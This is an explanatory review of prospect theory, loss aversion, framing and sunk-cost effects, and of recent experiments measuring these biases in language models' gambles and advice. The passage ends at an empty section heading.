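# Loss framing, sunk costs and risk seeking in language models making sequential decisions

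## Reference points, losses and sunk costs: the basic ideas

Psychologists and economists have studied how people choose under uncertainty for half a century, and have found that losses, including those already suffered, shift people's choices in regular ways. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, partly because people have begun to let these models handle their money. The trading platform Robinhood, for example, lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them through dedicated accounts, as Marks and Vollberg note in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026).

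An agent is a language model that acts in steps, uses tools and sees the results of its actions. Suppose an investor gives an agent a budget of 500 to bet with, and after a few rounds 400 is left. The agent can stop and return the 400, keep betting the same stake, or raise the stake to try to win back the missing 100. People in this position show three tendencies. They may see stopping as accepting a loss, and take a risk to avoid it that they would not take to secure an equal gain. They may continue a failing plan because of what they have already spent on it and cannot recover, which is called the sunk cost effect. They may also bet more after a loss, or bet a larger share of their remaining funds, which is called loss chasing.

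The action alone does not show whether any of this has happened. Continuing after a loss is sensible if the next bet is a good one, and even a poor gamble can be the right choice when only a large win would help and someone else would bear any further losses ("gambling for resurrection"). The mistake is to base the choice on the lost 100 itself, which is gone whichever option the agent picks.

### From expected value to prospect theory

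The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A bet that wins 100 with probability 0.46 and loses 100 with probability 0.54 has an expected value of 46 − 54 = −8. Expected utility keeps the weighting but replaces the sums of money with utilities, which measure how much each outcome is worth to the person choosing. If each extra 100 matters less to people the richer they are, they can rationally turn down a fair bet. In the classical theory, utility depends on final wealth, so an agent with 400 left should choose the same way whether it began with 500 or 300.

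Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979, drops that requirement. It describes what people do without claiming that they ought to do it. In the theory, the decision-maker measures outcomes as gains or losses from a level called the reference point. This is usually the state a person is used to, but it can also be one they expect or aspire to. For the agent above, it might be the present 400, the original 500, or a target in its instructions.

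Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of a gain or loss x this form:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

When the exponents α and β are below 1, each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before, so the step from 10 to 20 matters more than the step from 110 to 120. The parameter λ measures loss aversion, the extra weight of a loss over an equal gain, and λ = 1 means equal weight. The median estimates were α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, which give a gain of 100 a value of 57.5 and a loss of 100 a value of −129.5.

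These numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and lists of sure amounts. They received a flat fee and did not play the gambles for money. In a more direct check, the median student needed a possible win of 202 to accept an equal chance of losing 100. Marks and Vollberg cite a recent meta-analysis that puts average loss aversion a little lower, at about 1.96, but the 1992 figures are still a common human benchmark in tests of language models.

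The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. People act as though small probabilities were larger than they are, and moderate and high ones smaller. The 1992 formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ = 1 would leave probabilities alone. The median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 5 percent chance of a gain carries a weight of about 0.13 and a 90 percent chance a weight of only 0.71.

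### The reflection effect

Because the value curve flattens in both directions, people tend to prefer the sure option among gains and the gamble among losses. This pattern is called the reflection effect. The best-known demonstration is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the sure option. Another group of 155 read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.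 In this group, 78 percent chose the gamble.

The value function reproduces the switch. With the exponent of 0.88, borrowed from money only for illustration, saving 200 lives for certain is worth 105.9 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 92.8. Counted as deaths, the certain loss of 400 lives is worth −438.5 and the gamble −417.7, so the gamble is less bad. The reflection effect explains the opposite attitudes to risk, and the wording determines which of them applies. A change of choice when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains is a framing effect.

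Such preferences can cost money. In another problem from the 1981 paper, 84 percent of 150 students preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and 87 percent preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Most students (73 percent) made both choices, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the student wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to 86 other students, all of them picked the better one.

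The reflection effect reverses at low probabilities because of how people weight probabilities. In the 1992 experiment, when the probability was at least 0.5, the students made risk-seeking choices 87 percent of the time for losses and 10 percent of the time for gains. When it was 0.1 or less, they did so 20 percent of the time for losses and 78 percent of the time for gains. This is consistent with people buying both insurance and lottery tickets, and it means that losses do not always make people seek risk.

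### Betting to get back to even

In a sequence of decisions, people can keep using an earlier reference point after gains or losses have changed their position. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 example is a person at the racetrack who has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. If the reference point is the money they have now, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. If it is the money they had at the start of the day, the bet will either bring them back to even or increase their loss from $140 to $150, and prospect theory predicts more risk taking in that case.

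In a simpler case, a person has lost 100 and can make one more even-money bet of 100, which wins with probability 0.46. We use the 1992 value function without probability weighting. If the person measures outcomes from the starting point, stopping is a loss of 100, with a value of −129.5. Betting leads to 0 with probability 0.46 and a loss of 200 with probability 0.54, so its value is 0.54 × −238.3 = −128.7, which is slightly better, and the person bets. If the person measures outcomes from the present balance, stopping is worth 0 and betting is worth 0.46 × 57.5 − 0.54 × 129.5 = −43.4, so the person refuses.

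| Reference point | Value of stopping | Value of betting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −129.5 | −128.7 | Bet |
| Present balance | 0 | −43.4 | Stop |

The bet loses 8 on average in both rows. In the first row, every outcome is a loss or zero, so λ multiplies both sides and cancels, and loss aversion doesn't affect the decision to bet. The person bets because of the curvature alone, and only narrowly, since they would stop if the chance of winning fell below about 0.457. In the second row, the person declines mainly because of λ and would want a chance of about 0.69 before accepting. Putting probability weighting back in would make the bet more attractive from the starting point, because the 0.54 chance of losing shrinks to a weight of about 0.48, but it wouldn't change either choice.

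The theory therefore predicts chasing only once someone has set the reference point, and it has no formal rule for setting it. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people keep psychological accounts, and that a sunk cost effect arises when a decision belongs to an account that already shows a loss. Such an account can also discourage spending. In their 1981 paper, 88 percent of students who imagined losing a $10 bill on the way to the theatre said they would still buy a $10 ticket, but only 46 percent of those who imagined losing the ticket said they would buy another.

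Evidence on what people do after real losses is mixed. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) ran experiments with real money and found that people took more risk after a gain. After a loss, people were drawn to options that offered a chance to break even. *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* describes the same work as finding that people mostly became more cautious after a loss when they had no such chance. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* analyses individual betting records from horse racing and also finds safer bets after losses. Those bettors wanted to break even, but this did not necessarily lead them to make riskier bets. A language model that grows cautious after losing would thus be no less human-like than one that takes more risk to recover its losses.

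### Language models as experimental subjects

To test a language model, researchers put the choice into a prompt and record the answer. They repeat each question in separate conversations and report how often the model picks each option, because its answers can vary. The model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words and drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies, and at zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, asked every question 100 times at temperature 1. Before fitting the value function, they also checked whether each model could switch consistently between a gamble and a rising series of sure amounts. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo could, so a loss-aversion parameter would have been meaningless for the other seven models.

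Percentages from such tests resemble the human ones but measure something different. The 72 percent in the disease problem reflects how answers varied among 152 people, whereas the same figure from 100 runs of one model reflects how that model's answers varied from run to run.

Irrelevant details, such as which option comes first, can also change the result. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, in gain and loss versions, with the options in both orders and three different instructions about explaining the choice. Each model answered 324 questions, ten times each at temperature 1. Eight of the models were also tested with other opening phrases. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, made similar choices regardless of order or framing. Conversational models,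 which are tuned for dialogue and answer without such extended reasoning, were sensitive to both. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between the groups.

Some problems remain even in a careful design. Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5, but some reasoning models run only at their default, so differences between models may partly reflect different amounts of randomness. Ge and colleagues point out that λ cancels when every option is a loss, as it did in the betting example, so the data cannot separate strong loss aversion from mere consistency.

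Most of these experiments consist of a single question, with the odds and past losses stated in the prompt. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the sunk cost prompt for gpt-oss-120B also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning was more cost-effective. Adding a sentence about earlier investment made no difference, whereas the effect in people is about 35 percentage points. Because the prompt nearly gave away the right answer, this result is weak evidence about how a model behaves when it has to judge the prospects for itself. Counting final answers can also miss a smaller influence. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model named Jev refused to invest in every one of its 2,000 responses, but the probability it assigned to investing was several percentage points higher when money had already gone into the project.

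A task in which the model acts differs in several ways. The model usually has to infer the odds from results. Ge and colleagues tested a limited version of this by showing models lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, and conversational models then followed expected value much less closely. The model can also see its earlier answers. When Marks and Vollberg asked two models to rate how gains and losses would feel, the ratings were closer to proportional if the model could read its previous ones. The model's own bets also determine how much it has left. Finally, a run of losses may be evidence that the odds are bad, so a model that changes course after one can be learning from it.

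Models are hard to compare on such a task because each run unfolds differently. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) deals with this by giving every model the same prewritten history. Its sunk cost test uses a record of searches that led to a dead end, varies the length of the record, and compares the results with those from a neutral record set in the same simulated world. However, the models did not make the choices that led to the dead end.

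## Do language models weigh losses more than gains?

In choices between gambles with stated odds, most recently tested language models weigh losses about the same as gains. However, the method has weaknesses, and it can produce a precise-looking λ (the weight of losses relative to gains) for a model that has no stable attitude to losses.

### From choices to a value of λ

Marks and Vollberg started with three kinds of gambles, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. In a mixed gamble, the model could accept an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, or decline and get nothing. In a gain-only choice, it picked between an even chance of a win and a smaller sure win. In a loss-only choice, it picked between an even chance of a loss and a smaller sure loss.

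The next ingredient is a choice rule. Models do not always give the same answer, so the rule assigns a probability to taking the gamble:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ(V_gamble − V_sure)))

Here V is the value of each option under the value function, and μ measures how consistently the model's choices follow those values. At μ = 0 the model picks each option with equal probability, and at a high μ it nearly always picks the one with the higher value. Researchers then search for the values of λ, μ and the exponents that make the observed choices most probable.

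Only the mixed gambles show directly how a model weighs losses against gains. With the exponents set to 1, the difference in value between an even chance of winning 10 or losing 8 and getting nothing is (10 − 8λ)/2. The difference between an even chance of losing 10 and a sure loss of 4 is −5λ + 4λ = −λ. The choice rule multiplies these differences by μ, so the loss-only choice depends only on the product of μ and λ and cannot be used to estimate either one separately.

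| Parameters | Takes the loss-only gamble | Takes the mixed gamble |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, μ = 2 | 12% | 88% |
| λ = 2, μ = 1 | 12% | 5% |

Fitting all three kinds of choice together does not fully solve the problem. The gain-only choices then help to set μ, so if a model chooses more consistently among losses than among gains, the fit raises λ to account for the difference. Marks and Vollberg therefore estimated λ only from mixed gambles for all their models.

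Researchers also need to check how well the fitted rule describes the choices. One common measure, McFadden's R², is 0 when the rule does no better than a simple baseline and 1 when it predicts every choice with certainty. Researchers can also compare rival rules using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter.

### Estimates close to 1

In early estimates from 2024, Ross and colleagues found weaker loss aversion in GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo than in people. The fits were close, with an R² of 0.99 and 0.92, but their sample prompt gave the gamble's expected value, which a model could easily follow.

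In June 2026, Marks and Vollberg ran nine models 30 times each, with 90 choices per run, or about 2,700 choices per model. They compared how well five rules fitted those choices: expected value, expected utility, two versions of prospect theory, and a rule based on the models' own ratings of how outcomes would feel. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of nine models.

Eight of the nine models had estimates of λ between 0.88 and 1.19, compared with about 2 for humans. The estimate for Llama 4 Maverick was 1.59, but none of the rules fitted its choices well. The table shows how often each model took the gamble when the gamble's expected value was higher than, lower than or equal to that of the alternative. The last column, calculated from the fitted parameters, gives the win at which the model would be equally likely to accept or refuse an even chance of winning that amount or losing £10.

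| Model | Higher | Lower | Equal | λ | Win that balances a £10 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 1.03 | £10.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% | 1.08 | £10.40 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% | 1.08 | £10.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% | 1.04 | £11.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% | 1.05 | £11.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% | 1.19 | £10.50 |
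| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% | 0.88 | £4.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% | 1.03 | £11.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 1.59 | £14.00 |

The last column shows why λ is hard to compare between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a higher λ than Gemini 3 Flash but needs a smaller win to balance a £10 loss, because the two models' value curves bend by different amounts. A λ near the neutral value of 1 also does not mean that a model chose well. GPT-4o mini has a λ of 0.88, but its parameters imply that it would more often than not accept a gamble with an even chance of winning £5 or losing £10, and it took more than half of the gambles with a lower expected value.

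### What a good fit shows

Prospect theory can fit a model's choices best even if the model's preferences are not human-like. It contains expected value as a special case, with λ and the exponents all equal to 1. Before the penalty for extra parameters, it can never fit worse than expected value, and any small regularity that expected value misses will count in its favour.

In Marks and Vollberg's data, much of that regularity came from ties. In a second task, GPT-5 nano decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall by stated percentages. When it saw each choice separately, it bought every stock with a positive expected value and none with a negative one. Of the 1,350 stocks, 184 had an equal possible rise and fall, and it declined all of them. Expected value doesn't predict a choice in a tie, which is the only reason its R² was as low as 0.85. Prospect theory had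 an R² of 0.99, with a λ of 1.106.

That λ describes how the model broke ties. Among the amounts tested, the closest a gain came to a smaller loss was 10 percent against 9 percent, a ratio of 1.11. With exponents of 1, any λ above 1 and below 1.11 would predict the same choices. A chooser that follows expected value, and declines when accepting and declining have equal expected value, therefore looks slightly loss averse, with a nearly perfect fit. Marks and Vollberg therefore treat the estimate as uninterpretable.

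In the gambling task, prospect theory predicted 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's choices and expected value predicted 82 percent. Nearly all of the expected-value rule's errors were ties, where the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value. The scoring method counted ties as predictions to gamble, but the model usually took the sure option. When GPT-5 nano saw all the gambles in one list, the plain expected-value rule had the best BIC.

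The way the choices were presented also affected λ. In fits to all three kinds of choice, Kimi K2.5 had a λ of 1.07 when it saw each choice separately, 1.18 when it could also see its earlier answers, and 1.28 when all the choices were in one list. These differences are small compared with the gap between the models and people.

### How models say gains and losses would feel

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. When the models rated each outcome separately, eight of the nine gave gains more extreme ratings than equal losses at every amount, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so above about £2. This is the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 to £12 nearly the maximum rating, but rated losses of the same size at about −26. In an earlier human experiment with the same design, people's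 ratings of gains and losses were about equally strong.

One possible cause is training that rewards agreeable answers, but the imbalance also appeared in a base version of Llama 3.1, which had not received that training. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may instead learn it from written language, where positive words are more common than negative ones. They treat the base model result as preliminary because its data came from an earlier set of prompts.

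When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes in one list, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. GPT-5 nano no longer weighted gains more than losses, and Kimi K2.5 switched to weighting losses slightly more. A choice always involves comparing outcomes, which may be why the imbalance is mostly absent from the models' choices.

The ratings were also a poor guide to what the models chose, so a user who asks a model how it would feel about a loss learns little about how it would bet. The rule based on the ratings had the best BIC for Llama 4 Maverick, but it still fitted poorly, and that model had no access to its ratings when it chose. The other two models did have access to theirs. The money-based rules fitted GPT-5 nano's choices better than the ratings did. For Kimi K2.5, the ratings did better than a single money-based rule for all the runs, but not better than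 a separate prospect-theory fit for each run.

### Unstable estimates and probabilities in words

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, found a much wider spread of λ. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, using a design from an experiment in Vietnam that produced a human λ of 2.63. To get quick, intuitive answers, they switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values.

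They accepted a fit if the average error in the predicted choice shares was at most 0.20 and R² was at least 0.10. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B failed. The five models that passed had these values of λ:

| Model | λ | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.155 | 0.132 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.21 | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.134 | 0.225 |
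| GPT-5 Mini | 4.00 | 0.115 | 0.206 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models behave more as prospect theory predicts. The R² values broadly support this, although the middle-sized Qwen model fitted worse than the smallest one. However, passing the test did not make λ meaningful. The model with the lowest error has a λ of 0.01, which would mean that it almost ignores losses. Both 0.01 and 4.00 appear to be the limits of the search range for λ, so the best fit may lie outside them or the data may barely constrain λ.

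The design makes such results likely. Only seven of the 35 pairs involve both gains and losses, and the choice rule has no μ, which in effect fixes it at 1. Under this rule, very consistent choices can only be fitted by large differences in value. A chooser that always takes the higher expected value would pick the riskier lottery in six of the seven mixed pairs. If the exponent is 0.5, which is close to most of the fitted values, and probabilities are undistorted, the best-fitting λ for these seven pairs is about 0.2. The chooser gives losses and gains equal weight, but because its choices are so consistent, the fitted λ wrongly implies that it has little concern about losses.

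Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" and "doubtful". They first estimated what 14 of these expressions meant to each model by offering it a choice between a numerical chance of winning $100 and a chance described in words. They took the probability at which the model switched as the expression's meaning. They then used the closest expressions in the lotteries for the five open models, in four versions that changed one or both options.

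λ often moved a long way. For Qwen 2.5 32B it ranged from 0.95 to 2.01 across the four versions, and for Mistral 7B from 0.01 to 2.26. One version changed the wording only in lotteries without losses, yet Mistral's λ still fell from 0.57 to 0.01. Fitting all the parameters together lets a change in one part of the data affect the others, and the prompts also included the model's recent decisions.

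These shifts show that λ depends on wording, but vagueness may not be the only cause. For Llama 3.1 8B, the closest substitutes for 30 and 70 percent were "likely" and "almost certain". A lottery cannot be likely to pay one amount and almost certain to pay another, so the model may have been responding to a contradictory description.

### Preferences, beliefs and attempts at correction

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) took the simpler approach of counting how often models gave the typical human answer. They put 16 classic questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, and collected 100 answers to each. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to loss, risk and delay. The other ten were about beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample, and had answers that follow from logic or probability.

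GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer to the loss aversion question every time. Claude 3 Opus gave the human-like answer in 66 percent of its responses, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 88 percent. The models, even the four largest, differed too much to support a general claim about loss aversion.

Across the whole set, more advanced models gave fewer rational answers to preference questions and more to belief questions. Compared with older models, newer large models answered rationally 23 percentage points less often on preference questions and 41 points more often on belief questions. Compared with small models, large models answered rationally 33 points less often on preference questions and 24 points more often on belief questions. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may teach models human preferences, while more data and computing power may improve their grasp of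 statistics, but they did not test either explanation.

The label "rational" can mislead in the preference questions. One question gives the model a hypothetical $1,000 and a choice between a sure $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. It then gives the model a hypothetical $2,000 and a choice between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Bini and colleagues count choosing the sure option both times as rational, and choosing the sure gain and then the risky loss as human-like. But the two options have the same expected value each time, so a chooser that cares only about expected value could give either pattern.

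The trend towards human-like preferences also may not continue in later models. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 followed expected value more closely than the older GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Because the two studies used different questions, comparing them does not show that the trend has reversed, but it gives no reason to expect newer models to become steadily more loss averse.

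Bini and colleagues tried several ways to correct the answers by changing the prompt:

- Telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions.
- Telling it to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on belief questions.
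- Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor prompt brought no further improvement on the three questions about prospect theory.
- Adding a summary of prospect theory instead, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered rational answers to those three questions by 29 points.

Bini and colleagues attribute the last result to information overload. The summary may instead have made the typical human answers more prominent, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a developer who adds a warning about a bias needs to check that it helps.

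### What λ predicts about the next decision

A fitted λ, together with the exponents and μ, can help predict whether a model will accept another small gamble in the same format. For the eight models that prospect theory fitted best, the theory matched 73 to 95 percent of the choices, but Marks and Vollberg had used those same choices to fit it.

Parameters fitted to one kind of choice do not reliably predict other kinds, even within one experiment. Gemini 3 Flash's choices on mixed gambles yielded an exponent of 0.34 for losses. If that exponent applied to choices among losses, the model would prefer an even chance of losing £10 to a sure loss of £2. But Gemini took only 5.6 percent of all the gambles that had a lower expected value than the alternative, so it cannot have made such choices often.

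λ says even less about an agent that has already lost money. As in the earlier betting example, λ cancels if the agent counts from its starting balance, so a model with a λ of 1 could still take a bad bet to get back to even. Finding out whether it would requires choices in which every option is a loss, or in which the same outcomes appear once as gains and once as losses.

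## The same choice described as a gain or as a loss

A chooser who cares only about outcomes and their probabilities should make the same choice whether the outcomes are described as gains or as losses. Whether language models do this depends on both the model and the question. When arithmetic shows that one option is better, reasoning models usually pick it, whether the amounts are winnings or losses. When the options are equally good on average, or the question leaves out what is at stake, switching from gain wording to loss wording often changes the answer, sometimes even in reasoning models.

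### When two descriptions mean the same thing

The disease problem is the standard example of risky-choice framing, in which a chooser compares a sure outcome with a gamble. Attribute framing describes a single option by either its good side or its bad side, such as a treatment's 90 percent survival rate or its 10 percent death rate. People tend to like the option less when the description is negative. Loss wording can therefore make a gamble more attractive when the alternative is a sure loss, but make a risky action less attractive when there is nothing to compare it with.

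Neither effect has occurred if the second description changes the facts. A coach who plays safe when the score is level and takes risks when the team is far behind is responding to two different situations.

The disease problem may not pass this test. The gain version describes the sure option as saving 200 people and does not mention the other 400. A reader may take this to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average. In the loss version, the same reader may think that at least 400 people will die, which is worse than the gamble. Someone who reads the two versions this way has good reason to choose the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second.

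*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment in which people reported how they had read the number in the sure option of a similar problem, about 600 people in a war-torn region. Of those who answered, 64 percent had read it as "at least", 30 percent as "exactly" and 6 percent as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among people who had read it as "at least". When the sure option gave both numbers (200 saved and 400 not saved), only 24 percent read them as "at least", and the wording no longer affected choices.

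But ambiguity does not seem to explain the whole effect. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 1,697 American adults four choices each and varied whether the description of each option mentioned its good side, its bad side or both. People still chose differently when both versions described both options in full. An earlier experiment with the same design had found a difference in the same direction, but only 97 people took part in that comparison.

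*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* notes that people normally choose their words for a reason, so a listener can use them to infer the speaker's likely attitude. A client who mentions a 40 percent chance of failure rather than a 60 percent chance of success may be hinting at doubts. Language models learn from text by such speakers and may respond to the same hint.

### When one option is better on average

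Ge and colleagues used plain amounts of money, which leave less room for interpretation. Their three pairs of options appeared once as winnings and once as losses:

| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B | Better to win | Better to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33.00 | 32.64 | A | B |
| 5,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 | A | B |
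| 7 with probability 0.10 | 4 with probability 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | B | A |

Someone who follows expected value has to switch options in every pair when the winnings become losses. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, so the comparison is closer to a test of the reflection effect, although Ge and colleagues call it a change of framing.

Ge and colleagues compared models, people and a chooser that always follows expected value by correlating how often each picked a given option in each version of each question. The leading reasoning models in the study (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value chooser. The leading conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were all below 0.5. None of the seven chose much like the 360 people who took a matching test, and the closest, Claude Haiku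 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them. The people's correlation with expected value was only 0.14, probably because the pairs were of a kind that leads people to depart from it.

Ge and colleagues measured sensitivity to framing with this formula:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p_gain − (1 − p_loss)|

p_gain is the share of answers that pick a given option in the winning version, and p_loss is the share that pick the same option in the losing version. Reasoning models scored high, and conversational models scored much lower. People scored closer to the reasoning models, which surprised Ge and colleagues.

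The formula itself may explain much of the surprise. Applied to the choice between 5,000 with probability 0.80 and a sure 3,500, it gives these scores:

| Chooser | Takes the gamble to win | Takes the gamble to lose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Shows a full reflection effect | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |

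The typical human pattern earns a high score, so a high score does not show that a chooser treats gains and losses alike. A group of people who split evenly also scores high, and when Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the human data, choices among losses were close to random in the best fit.

A low score means that the chooser tends to choose the same option in both versions. A model that always picked the first option would also score low, and option order strongly affected the conversational models. These models were more sensitive to framing than people by this measure, but that does not mean they had a stronger version of the human framing effect. For the reasoning models, the correlation with expected value is better evidence than this score, and it suggests that they apply the same rule to gains and losses.

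The conversational models chose less in line with expected value when they were given lists of past payoffs instead of stated odds. The lists had less effect on the leading reasoning models. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed somewhat more. Most of the smaller open models changed a lot, including those trained to reason. People, by contrast, chose more in line with expected value with the lists than with stated odds. Many models did better with 100 past payoffs than with 20, so the length of the lists was probably not the problem.

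Asking for an explanation also changed the choices. Asking for one sentence brought most models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a brief mathematical explanation often undid part of that improvement. The prompt asked for a letter plus an explanation, so a model could give its answer before doing any mathematics.

The evidence that mathematical training separates the two groups comes from three pairs of related open models. In each pair, the version trained for mathematics or extended reasoning was closer to expected value, and its choices were easier to predict. When the odds were stated, the correlation between the fitted theory and the actual choices rose from 0.64 to 1.00 for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 0.57 to 0.99 for Qwen3 30B and from 0.73 to 1.00 for Olmo 3 7B.

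Six of the 20 models were versions of Olmo 3 saved at intermediate stages of training. The two 7B versions already differed after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The later stages had no systematic effect.

The Olmo comparison allows another explanation. The conversational version started from a saved copy of the reasoning version, so it had already received the reasoning training. The later conversational training may have weakened what the model had learned, and may also have stopped it from working through the problem before answering. Running one model with and without written reasoning would help separate these possibilities.

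### Advice when the payoffs are missing

Wording also affected reasoning models' answers to requests for advice. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that it will not. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain to each scenario, with the chance of success set at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent.

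Zhang and colleagues collected 6,644 complete sets of answers, each with a gain, a loss and a neutral version. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 percent of the sets. Only 0.63 percent of all sets switched between yes and no, and 98.1 percent of the changes were to or from "uncertain". Most changes were toward no. When the wording changed from gain to loss, 1,301 answers went from uncertain to no and 681 from yes to uncertain, together 92 percent of all changes.

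| Model | Sets in which the recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for answers to different wordings.

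Loss wording made the advice more cautious, whereas in the disease problem it makes people more willing to gamble. The scenarios describe one action and offer no sure alternative, so the result resembles attribute framing. The models also rated the action an average of 0.29 points riskier on a five-point scale under loss wording. The difference was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent and 0.11 points when it was 80 percent.

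Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It chose almost entirely by expected value in one and changed its advice in about a third of cases in the other. Differences between the questions can explain much of this contrast. In Ge and colleagues' pairs, a model can multiply each amount by its probability and compare the results. The startup scenario doesn't allow this calculation, because the user does not say how much they could gain or whether they would lose the full $8,000. No answer is clearly correct and "uncertain" is a reasonable reply, so a small change in how risky the action sounds can change the answer to "no". A forced choice between two options would have hidden some of these smaller shifts.

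Zhang and colleagues also tested two remedies. Telling the models to base their advice on the underlying probabilities reduced changes from 34.2 to 22.8 percent. Stating both probabilities in the prompt, such as a 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of failure, reduced them to 6.7 percent. This second remedy made the gain and loss versions identical, so the remaining changes are ordinary variation between runs. Developers can use it to treat differently worded requests the same way, but the experiment does not show that the models became less sensitive to wording.

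### A sure outcome against a gamble

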